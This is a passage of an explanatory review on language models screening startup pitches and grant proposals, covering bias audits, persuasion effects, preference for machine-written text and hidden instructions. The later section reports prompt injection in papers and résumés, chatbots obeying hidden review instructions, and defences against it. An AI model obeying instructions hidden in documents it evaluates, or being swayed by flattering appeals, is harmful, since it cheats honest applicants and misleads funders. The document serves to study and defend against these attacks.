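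Equal splitting could also be the correct answer to identical requests. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found that models always tied candidates who were identical or differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Either way, a funder learns little from giving a model four copies of one pitch under four names. It should also vary the pitches, as Lukk did, because that is closer to how the model will be used.

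### 26,000 evaluations of startup pitches

The most relevant test for venture capital is *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, by Botelho and colleagues. They gave OpenAI's GPT startup pitches that differed only in the founder's name, which they changed to suggest a different gender or race. Over 26,000 evaluations, GPT did not systematically give lower scores to founders from underrepresented minorities. It was less likely to rank them last, but no more likely to rank them first.

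An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model ranks pitches in groups of five, and a minority founder would normally have a 20% chance of each place. The model lowers the chance of last place to 10% and raises the chance of fourth place to 30%. The founder's average place improves from 3.0 to 2.9, but if the fund meets only the winner of each group, the founder's chance of a meeting is still 20%.

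The same pattern would matter more in grant triage. A funder that removed the bottom proposal from each group would remove the minority applicant 10% of the time and each of the others 22.5% of the time. So whether avoiding last place helps an applicant depends on where the funder makes its cut.

An early abstract of *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?* said GPT "modestly supported" minorities. The later abstract drops that phrase and says only that the model did not systematically score them lower, which is more consistent with their unchanged chance of winning.

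#### The second-opinion experiments

Botelho and colleagues then ran "Second Opinion" experiments, in which GPT evaluated a pitch alongside an input that imitated a biased human. Some inputs were openly about the founder's identity, while others presented the bias as neutral business criticism. GPT corrected the open bias more readily, but even those corrections were limited.

Suppose a colleague writes that investors won't take a woman seriously in this industry. The prejudice in that comment is explicit. Another colleague writes that the founder may lack the drive to expand the company. That could be a fair reading of a weak pitch, or it could be something the colleague says mostly about women. Neither a person nor a model can tell which from a single comment, so a firm would have to compare the comments on many similar founders.

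Botelho and colleagues call the overall pattern symbolic compliance, meaning that GPT suppresses overt discrimination without changing how it evaluates. This plausibly explains why GPT avoids placing minority founders last but does not help them win. However, the experiments show only GPT's behavior, and other causes could produce the same rankings. Training might simply have made GPT less likely to judge certain founders harshly.

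The second-opinion result is a warning for any firm that wants a model to check its partners' judgement. Investors rarely write down that they are rejecting someone for being a woman. They write about risk, experience or market size, and GPT was less likely to correct that kind of criticism.

### Audits of other decisions

Far more studies have tested models on job applicants than on founders. Many of the hiring studies found that models favoured women or minorities. Knowledge at Wharton describes an audit in which models rated women and people of colour above White men with the same qualifications. *JobFair*, a test of ten models summarised in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), found that seven showed significant bias against men in at least one industry.

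An and colleagues gave five models about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned qualifications. The models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men, as the researchers explain in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*. Reporting only the average for all Black applicants could have obscured the bias against Black men, because a gain for Black women might offset it.

The results also depend on whether models rate people individually or compare them. Rozado (2026) found a disparity when models chose between two candidates, but near parity when they scored résumés one at a time. In Lukk's test, models rated Black claimants 0.09 points higher than White ones on a five-point scale. When the same models ranked claimants side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 places below White ones and showed no clear effect for Black claimants.

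Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether that reversal appears in hiring, lending and medical triage. They fixed their main test in advance and sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The reversal did not appear, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of race or gender.

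This is good evidence that any racial penalty in the hiring rankings was tiny. The estimates for lending and medical triage were less precise, so a penalty as small as the one Lukk reported could have gone undetected there. The position effect is easier to deal with, since a funder can shuffle the applications and average the results.

A model that shows no bias with a simple prompt may still show bias in a working system. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that models that had seemed unbiased showed gaps of up to 12% in interview rates when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Venture funds are far more selective than that, and they put their own preferences in the prompt. A fund should run the name-swap test with its actual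 prompt and cut-off, and repeat it whenever it changes the prompt, the cut-off or the model.

### Equal averages and unequal chances

Most audits compare groups' average scores. But an applicant gets a meeting or a grant only by scoring above a cut-off, and two groups with the same average can have very different chances of clearing it.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women of equal merit apply to a fund, and a model gives both groups an average score of 60. The standard deviation is 10 for the men's scores and 7 for the women's, perhaps because the model scores women more cautiously, closer to the middle of the scale. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the result is as follows.

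| | 500 men | 500 women |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60 | 60 |
| Score below 45 | 33 | 8 |
| Score of 75 or more | 33 | 8 |

A venture fund that meets founders with scores of at least 75 would meet four times as many men as women, and a grant funder that rejects everyone below 45 would also reject four times as many men, even though men and women have the same average score. Anyone auditing a screen should therefore count how many people in each group pass the cut-off, as well as comparing averages.

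Small differences in average scores can also matter more than they seem to, because models often use only a narrow part of the scale. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* reports that in one of the British grant competitions, reviewers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.82 on a six-point scale, while Gemma 3 27B's had a standard deviation of 0.29. As a hypothetical example, suppose two groups of 500 applicants submit proposals, a scorer unfairly takes 0.05 points off each proposal from one group, and the funder rejects the lowest-scoring fifth overall. If the scores were spread as widely as the reviewers', the funder would reject about 104 proposals from the penalised group and 96 from the other. If they were spread like Gemma's, it would reject about 112 and 88.

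Averages can also hide biases that cancel out. Researchers at Bocconi University had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, then had models screen them. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones. An average across many fields therefore wouldn't show a fund that invests only in robotics whether a model is biased in that field.

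### Signals that remain without a name

Removing names from a pitch deck or proposal removes one direct cause of bias but leaves many other clues. A women's college or a girls' school reveals gender almost as clearly as a name. An employer in Lagos, a home address or membership of a professional society may suggest race or nationality. A one-year gap in a scientist's publications may suggest parental leave.

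A model can put women at a disadvantage without inferring the applicant's gender. If it deducts ten points for a career gap, and 20% of women but only 5% of men have one, women lose two points on average and men lose half a point. A name-swap test would not detect this bias, because changing Anna to Anders leaves the career gap in the application.

Writing can also reveal identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test of nine open-weight models in which the prose of résumés revealed demographic identity even without identifying details. It also cites work in which models made racist decisions based only on dialect. A system that transcribes video pitches would receive much more dialect than one that reads pitch decks, since few founders write decks in dialect.

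In the Bocconi experiment, models wrote résumés after being told the applicant's gender. A classifier identified the intended gender of 81% of these résumés, even after the researchers had removed direct references to it. The figure may not apply to documents that people write themselves, but it suggests that an applicant who asks a chatbot for help could end up with more gendered text than they would have written. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) reports that the biases accumulate from résumé writing to the first selection.

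A model may recognise an anonymous applicant from their work. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the authors' names from ten scientific papers, but GPT-4o-mini still identified who had written six of them. The model had no internet access, but its training data probably included earlier versions of the papers or news coverage of them. The researchers had to rewrite titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised the papers. A well-known scientist's grant proposal may be just as easy to identify.

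Hiding identity is still worth trying, especially for grants. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that including race and gender shifted GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 logits, enough to move a 50% chance of a yes to 98%. The average ignores the direction of each shift, so it measures how much the answers changed, not how much any one group was disadvantaged. In a separate test, the model was systematically more positive about some groups.

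Venture funds would find it harder to hide who the founders are, because much of their judgement is about the founders. DealsFlow, for example, gives the founders twice the weight of the company's vision. A fund could remove names and photographs but keep the career history, which contains most of the indirect clues. VCBench replaces a university's name with its world ranking, which makes a founder harder to recognise but still lets the model favour elite universities.

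Removing these details can also discard useful information. A founder's previous job may reveal their social background, but it may also show that they know the industry. A fund can instead test whether a detail predicts success among founders with otherwise similar records, but it will seldom have enough data because each fund has only a few large successes.

### Institution, field and country in research funding

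There is little direct evidence on how models treat different groups of grant applicants. The study of British proposals did not compare groups of applicants, and Sandström and Thelwall removed personal details from the Swedish proposals before scoring them. The best evidence therefore comes from studies of journal articles, which report finished work that has usually passed peer review, whereas the reader of a proposal has to trust that the applicant can do the work.

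#### Institution

Howell and colleagues tested the effect of institutions with ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. GPT-4o-mini judged each paper under 40 invented author names at four universities. These were Harvard, Stanford and two less prestigious public universities in the same states. The model acted as both editor and reviewer, producing 402,500 responses.

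The model rated the quality of papers from the less prestigious universities about 1% lower when acting as editor and 0.6% lower when acting as reviewer. It also recommended rejection more often (7.2% versus 6.7%), but that increase was not robust to correction for the number of tests. The average effects of gender and race were 0.3% or less, but the difference between women's and men's rejection rates was 1.6 percentage points less favourable to women at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

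These effects are small, but they were measured on excellent papers, which offer few grounds for rejection. Howell and colleagues expect that prestige could matter more for borderline work. They also cite a test of nine models on machine-learning papers, which found a consistent preference for highly ranked institutions and smaller gender effects that varied by model. Developers have worked hard to reduce racial and gender bias, but Howell and colleagues suggest that they have given less attention to bias from institutional prestige.

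People favour prestigious institutions too. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked universities. The study of GPT-4o-mini had no human reviewers for comparison, so it can't show whether using a model would reduce or increase this bias.

The case against using prestige is also weaker for proposals than for articles. The university named on a finished paper adds nothing to the work, but a proposed experiment may depend on a laboratory's equipment and technicians. The EPSRC criteria in the prompts for the British proposals include how the applicant's research environment will contribute to the project, so a model has to consider the institution. A funder could make it easier to tell relevant resources from reputation by asking for the specific equipment and support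 available instead of the university's name.

#### Gender, field and method

A model can produce a gender gap in research scores without being given any names. In *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) examined scores for 89,744 articles submitted to Britain's 2021 national research assessment. ChatGPT scored the articles from their titles and abstracts alone. Those with a male first author scored slightly higher in most fields.

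Kousha and Thelwall then compared each article's rank under ChatGPT with its rank under the official assessment. Men's articles gained more than women's from the switch to ChatGPT in 23 of 34 fields. The difference was statistically significant in 13 fields and favoured men in 11 of them. The official scores for individual articles no longer exist, so the comparison used the average score of the author's department, a crude substitute that may account for some of the gap.

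The complexity of the abstracts did not explain the pattern, but topics and methods might. Earlier studies that Kousha and Thelwall cite found that ChatGPT gave higher scores to theory, statistics and experiments, and lower scores to surveys. In some fields, women are more likely than men to use interviews and other qualitative methods. A model that undervalued those methods would lower women's average scores even if it saw no names.

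*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) found that, in clinical medicine, ChatGPT-4o mini gave relatively higher scores to theoretical biology than to studies with patients. One suggested reason is that the biology papers state their originality more explicitly. If the model scored proposals in the same way, a medical charity using it could reject careful clinical trials because they sounded less novel. The "la Caixa" models are trained on past reviewers' scores, so they could learn a similar bias from the reviewers.

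#### Country and second-language writing

In *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Kurt (2024) used ChatGPT 4o-mini to score 117,650 journal articles from their titles and abstracts. The articles came from 26 fields and were published between 2003 and 2023. Biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics had the highest average scores, and veterinary science had the lowest. Newer articles scored higher than older ones in almost every comparison.

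Articles from the ten countries that publish the most generally scored higher, with India the main exception. Thelwall and Kurt point out that India spends comparatively little on research, so its lower scores may reflect fewer resources rather than bias in the model. Among the ten countries, articles with a Canadian first author scored relatively well in all 26 fields. English-speaking countries had no clear advantage over Italy, France and Germany.

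That last result is mildly reassuring for people who write in a second language, but the study did not test their proposals. It covered only journals in a major database, and published articles have usually been edited. In veterinary science, medicine and agriculture, journals from countries where English is not the main language were also overrepresented among those with the lowest scores. Some of their abstracts were translations. Their low scores could be due to lower-quality research, awkward English or shorter abstracts.

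A funder could easily test for a language penalty directly by having editors improve the English in past proposals without changing the science, then comparing the model's scores for the two versions. It could test for career-stage bias by changing only the date of an applicant's doctorate, which none of these studies of articles did. Applicants can already use AI to polish their English, and a model's preference for machine-written text might then hide a language penalty or replace it with an advantage.

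Thelwall and Kurt recommend adjusting scores for field and year. The simplest way to adjust for field is to rank proposals within each field and reject the same share of each. This stops a model from rejecting more veterinary proposals just because it scores the whole field low. But it assumes that proposals in different fields are equally good on average, and it doesn't correct a model's preference for certain methods within a field. UKRI will have to consider year in its planned trial on past proposals, because comparing scores across several rounds could make older ideas look weaker than they were when first proposed.

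## Persuasive wording, machine-written text and hidden instructions

An applicant can raise a model's score without improving the project by using persuasive language, such as a claim that experts approve of the plan, or by having a language model write or polish the text. Persuasion and polishing are ordinary parts of asking for money. An applicant can also try to cheat through prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in the file that tells the funder's model to give a high score.

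### Persuasive wording

The best controlled evidence comes from mathematics, where a writer's tone should not affect the mark. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took problems from six maths collections, had GPT-4o write solutions containing deliberate errors, and had people check them. Fourteen language models then marked the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without a short appeal to the marker.

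The table covers the four models whose full results appear in the main paper. Each appeal had 24 tests, one for each combination of model and collection. The averages include the tests in which the appeal failed.

| Appeal to | Tests in which the score rose | Average change, four models | Average change, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marker's own past judgements | 22 of 24 | +3.2% | +1.7% |
| Fair return for the writer's effort | 23 of 24 | +2.2% | +1.6% |
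| The marker's role and values | 20 of 24 | +1.8% | about 0 |
| An expert's approval | 18 of 24 | +1.5% | −1.0% |
| The marker's vanity | 16 of 24 | +0.4% | −1.1% |
| Other people's agreement | 11 of 24 | −0.7% | −4.5% |
| Pity | 7 of 24 | −1.0% | −1.8% |

The paper's own averages are higher because they include only the tests in which the score rose. Across all tests, some appeals seem to have no effect or to lower the score. For example, claiming that most people agreed with the solution lowered GPT-4o's scores on all six collections.

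Combining appeals had a larger effect than using one alone. On one mid-sized model, Qwen 2.5 14B, the most effective pair raised marks by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the collection. Telling that model to ignore persuasion helped against some appeals but not others, and asking it to explain its reasoning tended to make the problem worse. Larger models were not reliably harder to persuade.

Even a 3% rise could matter when scores are as closely bunched as Gemma 3 27B's were in the British tests. If an appeal raised a typical score of 4.7 by 3%, the proposal would gain 0.14 points, about half of Gemma's standard deviation in one competition. That would lift a proposal from the 10th percentile to about the 21st, just enough to survive a cut that removed the bottom fifth.

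This calculation assumes that an effect found in maths marking carries over to proposals, and there seems to be no published test of these appeals on proposals or pitches. Such a test would be harder to interpret because some appeals give good reason to rate a project more highly, as when a hospital promises to recruit patients for a clinical trial, whereas an expert's approval does nothing to improve a wrong sum. Researchers would therefore have to add only claims that told the reader nothing about the project.

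Models may also mark applicants down for being candid about risks. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found signs that model reviewers gave lower scores to papers whose main contribution was to expose failures, risks or limitations, even when experts had rated them about the same as other papers. Those papers were about risks in AI systems, which is different from admitting that one's own experiment might fail. But a funder that asks applicants to describe their project's risks should check that its model doesn't give lower scores to those who answer honestly.

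Hwang and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that the length of an answer can bias models acting as judges. Page limits give grant applicants little room to exploit this, but pitch decks often have no page limit.

### Text written by a model

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Laurito and colleagues tested whether models prefer model-written text. They collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write descriptions of the same items. The five models then chose between the human version and a model's version, seeing each pair in both orders.

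The preference for machine-written text was strongest for product descriptions. All five models chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time. Human judges did so only 36% of the time, so the models were not simply choosing writing that people would also have preferred.

On average across every combination of writer and judge, the judge chose the machine-written version 78% of the time for products, 63% for films and 61% for paper abstracts. Abstracts are the closest of these to a grant proposal, and product descriptions are probably the closest to a pitch deck. These results suggest that founders would gain more than scientists from using chatbot-written text.

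In LLM-REVal, model reviewers also gave higher scores to whole papers written by models, while human annotators more often preferred those written by people. Models similarly favoured AI-written research plans in all eight physics projects, against the view of most human reviewers. None of these studies used real funding applications.

#### Using the same model as the funder

An applicant might gain even more by using the same model as the funder. Language models work by predicting text, and some research has found that they give higher scores, when used as judges, to text they can easily predict. A model's own writing should be especially easy for it to predict. If a funder screened with Gemma, an applicant who drafted with Gemma would then have an advantage over one who used GPT or wrote without a model.

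Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for this advantage by reanalysing the data from Laurito and colleagues. He modelled the share of choices won by writer *i* when model *j* was the judge as

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *γ* (if *i* = *j*) + error

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a*ᵢ measures how much judges in general favor writer *i*, *b*ⱼ measures how much judge *j* favors machine-written text in general, and *γ* is the extra share a model gives to its own writing.

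Across all the data, the estimated added advantage of writing with the funder's own model, *γ*, was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). If a funder's model prefers a machine-written proposal to an equally good human-written one 61% of the time, using the funder's own model would raise that to about 63%, so most of the advantage would come from using any model at all.

The result covers five models released by 2024. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he says the question bears on his business. Other studies in his review found that judges favoured models from their own family by 3 to 12 points, which would matter more. A study of 20 judges found that eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down. An applicant could not count on a bonus for matching the funder's model, but the funder would have to test its own system to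 rule one out.

### Rehearsing against the model

Style sways people too. *Ghost Framing Theory* (2026), a paper on how founders use AI to frame their pitches, cites psychological research showing that fluent language often seems more truthful and credible even when it has little substance. It also describes junior investors who quietly run pitch decks through AI tools before a partner sees them. If style sways human readers this easily, a funder might lose little by replacing them with a model.

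Applicants can test a proposal on a public model as often as they like, which they cannot do with the actual review panel. They can write many versions, score them all and submit the one that scores highest. Ding and colleagues put the cost of one comparison of neutron proposals at less than half a cent, so 100 trials at that price would cost less than 50 cents.

If rewording a proposal moved the model's score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best of ten versions would score about 0.15 points above a typical one, and the best of 100 about 0.25 points above. With scores spread as narrowly as Gemma's, the first gain would move an average proposal to about the 70th percentile and the second to about the 81st.

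#### Experiments with rewritten papers

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a language model papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, along with an AI review of each, and asked it to improve them. After one round of rewriting, AI reviewers scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average, on a scale where human reviewers averaged 4.3.

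Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering", because the rewriting is supposed to change the style but not the science. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, object that the instructions did not limit the model to cosmetic changes and may have encouraged bigger ones. Some of the gain could therefore come from clearer explanations, which deserve credit, or from invented material.

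Hatzel and colleagues ran a longer test on 984 papers submitted to conferences on language technology. One model reviewed each paper and proposed an edit, a second check rejected edits of the wrong type, and the cycle ran ten times. They tried several sets of rules, from allowing only cosmetic changes to allowing invented results. The method worked only in some scenarios, and in the main result, scores rose for 36% of papers.

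Because a model's scores vary from run to run, some papers would have scored higher even if the edits had done nothing, so the edits probably do not account for the whole 36%. However, a real applicant would do better than the experiment's average by going back to an earlier draft whenever the score fell.

These experiments used the same model, or the same review, for practice and for the final score. Applicants may not know which model a funder uses, and they will seldom have its prompt. Keeping both secret should reduce the gains from practice, but probably not to zero. In the tests by Baumann and colleagues, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores, so practising on one model should help somewhat with another.

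#### Rehearsal in practice

Applicants do not need special software for this. *Assisting Research Proposal Writing with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure in which AI systems score a proposal and GPT revises it using the scores, repeating until the proposal meets the desired standard. In the *Shark Tank* study, Katcharovski and Maxwell used a single prompt to ask GPT-4 whether each startup deserved a deal and how the founder could improve the pitch. A founder could use the same prompt before applying.

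Each applicant's advantage should shrink as more people rehearse, but if nearly all the proposals look good, a model has less basis for distinguishing them. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, quoted by Times Higher Education, predict that reviewers facing large numbers of high-quality applications will have to make "largely arbitrary choices" between them.

Rehearsing a proposal with a model has some benefits too. It can help a scientist writing in a second language explain a good idea properly, or help a founder see that the pitch never mentions who the customers are. It becomes a problem when a change raises the model's score without making the proposal clearer or more accurate. Models are likely to miss the difference, because when Thorne and colleagues made proposals less clear, the model reviewers they had built almost never detected the change.

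### Hidden instructions

In July 2025, reporters at Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers on the preprint server arXiv containing invisible instructions for any AI system reading them to give a favourable review, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, counted 18 such papers. One author planned to withdraw their paper, while another defended the instructions as a test of whether reviewers were breaking the rules by using AI.

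Lin treats hiding instructions in a paper as research misconduct. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took a similar view in a statement quoted by Enago, a company that sells services to authors. ICML compared a hidden instruction to a bribe, which is wrong to offer even though the reviewer is not supposed to accept it. An author who only wanted to catch careless reviewers could have used a harmless instruction instead of one that asked for praise.

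ICML's 2026 rules forbid authors from hiding instructions in their papers, which can be rejected if they do, but the practice has continued elsewhere. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reported the retraction of a biomechanics paper that had contained a hidden instruction. It also describes how Nick Brown, a researcher who investigates suspicious publications, found an instruction in a preprint whose journal version did not contain it.

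Conference organisers have also used hidden instructions. ICML hid text in the papers it sent to reviewers so that reviews written by AI would contain telltale phrases. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, over violations of its policy on AI reviewing. *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a similar effort by NeurIPS, another large AI conference. One reviewer, Sören Auer, initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text.

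#### How well they work

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, Torrielli (2025) put hidden instructions into 100 computer science papers and uploaded them to ChatGPT and Gemini through their ordinary websites. The chatbots followed the instructions 78% of the time. Newer models may resist better, and a screening system's own prompt could raise or lower that rate. Masnick and Moody report on Techdirt that when lawyers tried hidden text on several AI models, some models pointed it out and others did not.

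#### How common they are

There appear to be no publicly documented cases of hidden instructions in grant applications, pitch decks or accelerator applications. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Anyone can search preprints for hidden text, but funding applications are confidential, and a funder that found an instruction might reject the applicant without telling anyone.

Job applications are the closest comparison for which there is good data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden content in about 1%. More than 90% of the résumés with hidden content contained only extra material, such as lists of skills, and no instruction to the model. At most about 200 résumés, or one in 1,000, therefore contained an instruction.

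Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports that the number of résumés with hidden content rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of such résumés had fallen slightly in the most recent year, after jumps in 2024, while the total kept growing because more people applied. The sevenfold rise therefore seems to reflect the volume of applications more than applicants' honesty. The researchers did not test whether the hidden content got anyone hired.

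Hidden instructions have also turned up closer to research funding. In July 2026, a Stanford postdoctoral researcher, Ya'el Courtney, found them in several applications for a laboratory technician's job, according to Search Engine Journal. In May 2026, two lawyers in Brazil received a court penalty for using hidden instructions. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a briefing by the law firm Kilpatrick, calls it the first reported court penalty for the practice.

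If applicants for funding behaved like job applicants, a fund with 1,000 applications would receive about ten with hidden content and perhaps one with a hidden instruction. Even one such application could matter to a venture fund that invests in one of every 101 companies it considers. The honest applicant who lost a place would bear most of the harm.

### Defences

Funders can stop hidden instructions more easily than persuasive or polished writing, because they can remove text that no human reader was meant to see but have to leave the applicant's argument in place.

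#### Converting and checking the file

Software that extracts text from a PDF usually collects hidden text too. A system like DealsFlow, which works from extracted text, could therefore receive an instruction that its analysts never see. Converting the file to plain text does not remove the instruction, although someone who reads the converted version may notice it. Auer found some of the NeurIPS text because he had converted the PDFs to Word documents.

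A safer method is to run character recognition on an image of each page, which should leave out most text that a person could not see. This does not stop style from affecting the scores. Hatzel and colleagues used character recognition to prepare their papers, and rewriting still raised many of the scores.

A funder can also look for the hidden text directly. Zhang and colleagues built a detector that compares the visible page with the extracted text, and *PhantomLint* (2025) describes another tool for finding hidden instructions in documents. General-purpose detectors did poorly on résumés because the few suspicious words were mixed in with much more ordinary text. The problem could be worse for proposals, which are usually longer.

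Automatically rejecting applications that contain hidden text would be a mistake, because some applicants may have used a template without knowing the text was there. A staff member should look at the file and ask the applicant about it.

#### Separating instructions from applications

The funder's software can also keep its instructions to the model separate from the applicant's text, so that the model treats the application only as material to assess. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested this on invented résumés with nine ways of hiding text, counting an attack as successful only if it changed the screening result. Separation alone stopped every attack, while filters without separation let 16.7% succeed. One independent researcher devised the attacks, so the result does not prove that separation would stop every attacker, but it suggests that a funder should not rely on filters alone.

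#### Structured fields

A funder can ask for specific facts instead of a persuasive account. A startup has less room for rhetoric when it reports how many customers paid it last month than when it writes a slide about traction. A grant form can ask for the sample size and the equipment already available. Software can then check the answers or pass them to the model without the surrounding prose.

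This works best for eligibility and financial information. The merit of a research proposal lies largely in its argument, which a form cannot reduce to numbers. Applicants can also rehearse their answers to any question that allows a paragraph-long response.

#### Several models

Using several models can help staff notice a hidden instruction that works on only some of them, because the models would disagree sharply. It helps less with polished writing. All five models in the study by Laurito and colleagues preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, so a vote among them would have had the same bias. A human reviewer would add more independence than another model.

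#### Interviews

In *Resume Screening Was Never Built to Be a Trust Boundary*, Flanagan (2026) recommends structured interviews, in which trained people ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers against set criteria. Hidden text cannot influence a live conversation, and an applicant who doesn't understand a machine-written proposal will struggle to defend it. The article appears on the website of a company that serves recruiters.

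However, interviews come after the first screen. If weak but polished proposals took ten of the roughly 80 interview places at "la Caixa", the interviewers could reject them but would never meet the ten applicants who missed out.

#### Checking claims

Verification addresses the problem more directly because it checks whether a claim is true, however well it is worded. DealsFlow, for example, caps unsupported scores, which is meant to stop a founder from getting the highest marks by describing the same unproven customers more confidently.

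Grant funders can check references, preliminary results and promises from partners. References deserve particular attention because *Assisting Research Proposal Writing with Large Language Models* warns that AI-written proposals may contain invented ones. But nobody can verify beforehand that an experiment will work, and reviewers' judgement about that often determines which proposals get funded.

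#### Limiting what a score can do

Mintz (2026), a law firm advising employers, considers meaningful human review the most important safeguard and also recommends limiting an AI tool's authority. A manipulated score gains an applicant little if the model only suggests a reading order and staff read every application. But if the model rejects half the applications before staff see them, a difference of a few tenths of a point can determine which ones are read.

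Before choosing between these arrangements, a funder could test how much rewriting changes its model's scores. It could take 200 past proposals, have two or three common language models rewrite them without changing the project, and have specialists check that the project is the same. Scoring both versions would show how many proposals crossed the cut-off because of the rewriting. If 30 of the 200 did, the funder's model would be selecting partly for chatbot use.

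## Whether funding becomes more alike

Language models could make funded projects more alike in three ways. Applicants who write with the same chatbots may submit similar proposals. A model trained on past decisions may favour projects that resemble earlier winners. And funders that screen with the same model may reject the same applicants.

Nearly all the direct evidence is about AI-assisted writing, which researchers have measured in large numbers of real proposals and awards. Nobody seems to have tested whether a funder that screens with a language model ends up with a less varied set of projects. The evidence on screening comes from older prediction tools in venture capital, from automated hiring and from theory.

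### Applicants who write with the same tools

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, collected about 5,700 confidential grant applications, including unsuccessful ones, from two large American universities. The applications went to NIH or the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most fields. The researchers also analysed the public abstracts of about 131,000 NIH and NSF grants that began between 2021 and 2025.

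#### Measuring AI use and distinctiveness

To estimate how much of the text in abstracts came from a language model, the researchers took thousands of abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and expand it again. They compared how often words appeared in the two versions. For example, if a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of rewritten ones, and 2% of the sentences in a new batch contain it, about a quarter of the batch looks machine-written, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. The method finds the share that best fits many words at once.

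AI use rose sharply but unevenly from 2023. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, there was almost no sign of it in one group, while the estimated share in another was around 10% to 15%.

Semantic distinctiveness is how much a proposal's content differs from recently funded work. The researchers converted each abstract into an embedding and calculated its average distance from the abstracts of all proposals the same agency had funded the year before. They then ranked the abstracts within each agency and year, from 0 for the least distinctive to 100 for the most.

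This measures how close a project is to the middle of the agency's portfolio. A near-copy of one old grant in an obscure field could count as highly distinctive, because it would be far from everything else. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) says that the AI-assisted ideas "often replicate prior projects", but the study did not test for replication.

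The main results compare each investigator's proposals or grants with that investigator's other proposals or grants. In the table, "high" AI use means the 75th percentile and "low" means the 25th.

| High compared with low AI use | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of awards | 5 points lower | 4 points lower |
| Chance of winning a grant | No clear difference | 4 percentage points higher |
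| Publications from the grant | No clear difference | 5% more |
| Publications among the most cited 5% | No clear difference | No clear difference |

More AI use was also associated with lower distinctiveness in the confidential applications to both agencies, so the pattern existed before reviewers made any selections.

The drop is modest and would move an award from the middle of the ranking to about the 45th percentile. It also doesn't show that either agency's portfolio narrowed over time, because the researchers ranked each year's grants only against one another. The average score would be about 50 however varied the grants were.

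#### Why the two agencies differ

In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian says the team can only speculate about the NIH advantage. As far as he knows, people review the proposals at both agencies. NIH reviewers may prefer incremental projects that look easy to carry out, and a chatbot may help applicants write proposals that fit that description.

The gap in publications could have other causes. NSF projects may take longer to produce papers, and they often produce software, datasets or training instead. Subject matter does not seem to explain the gap, because the differences between the agencies remained when the team looked only at biomedical research, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding—But at What Cost?* (2026).

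The difference in success rates might not be real. The study had fewer than half as many decided applications for NSF as for NIH, and the 95% confidence interval for its NSF estimate includes an advantage as large as NIH's. The difference in publications is much clearer.

#### Why the links may not be causal

The NIH advantage appears only when the researchers compare each investigator with themselves. Without that adjustment, AI use had no clear relationship with success. The direction of the link with NIH publications also depends on the adjustments. In the raw data, heavier AI use was associated with fewer papers. There was no clear association after the researchers adjusted for field and year, and a positive one after they also adjusted for the investigator.

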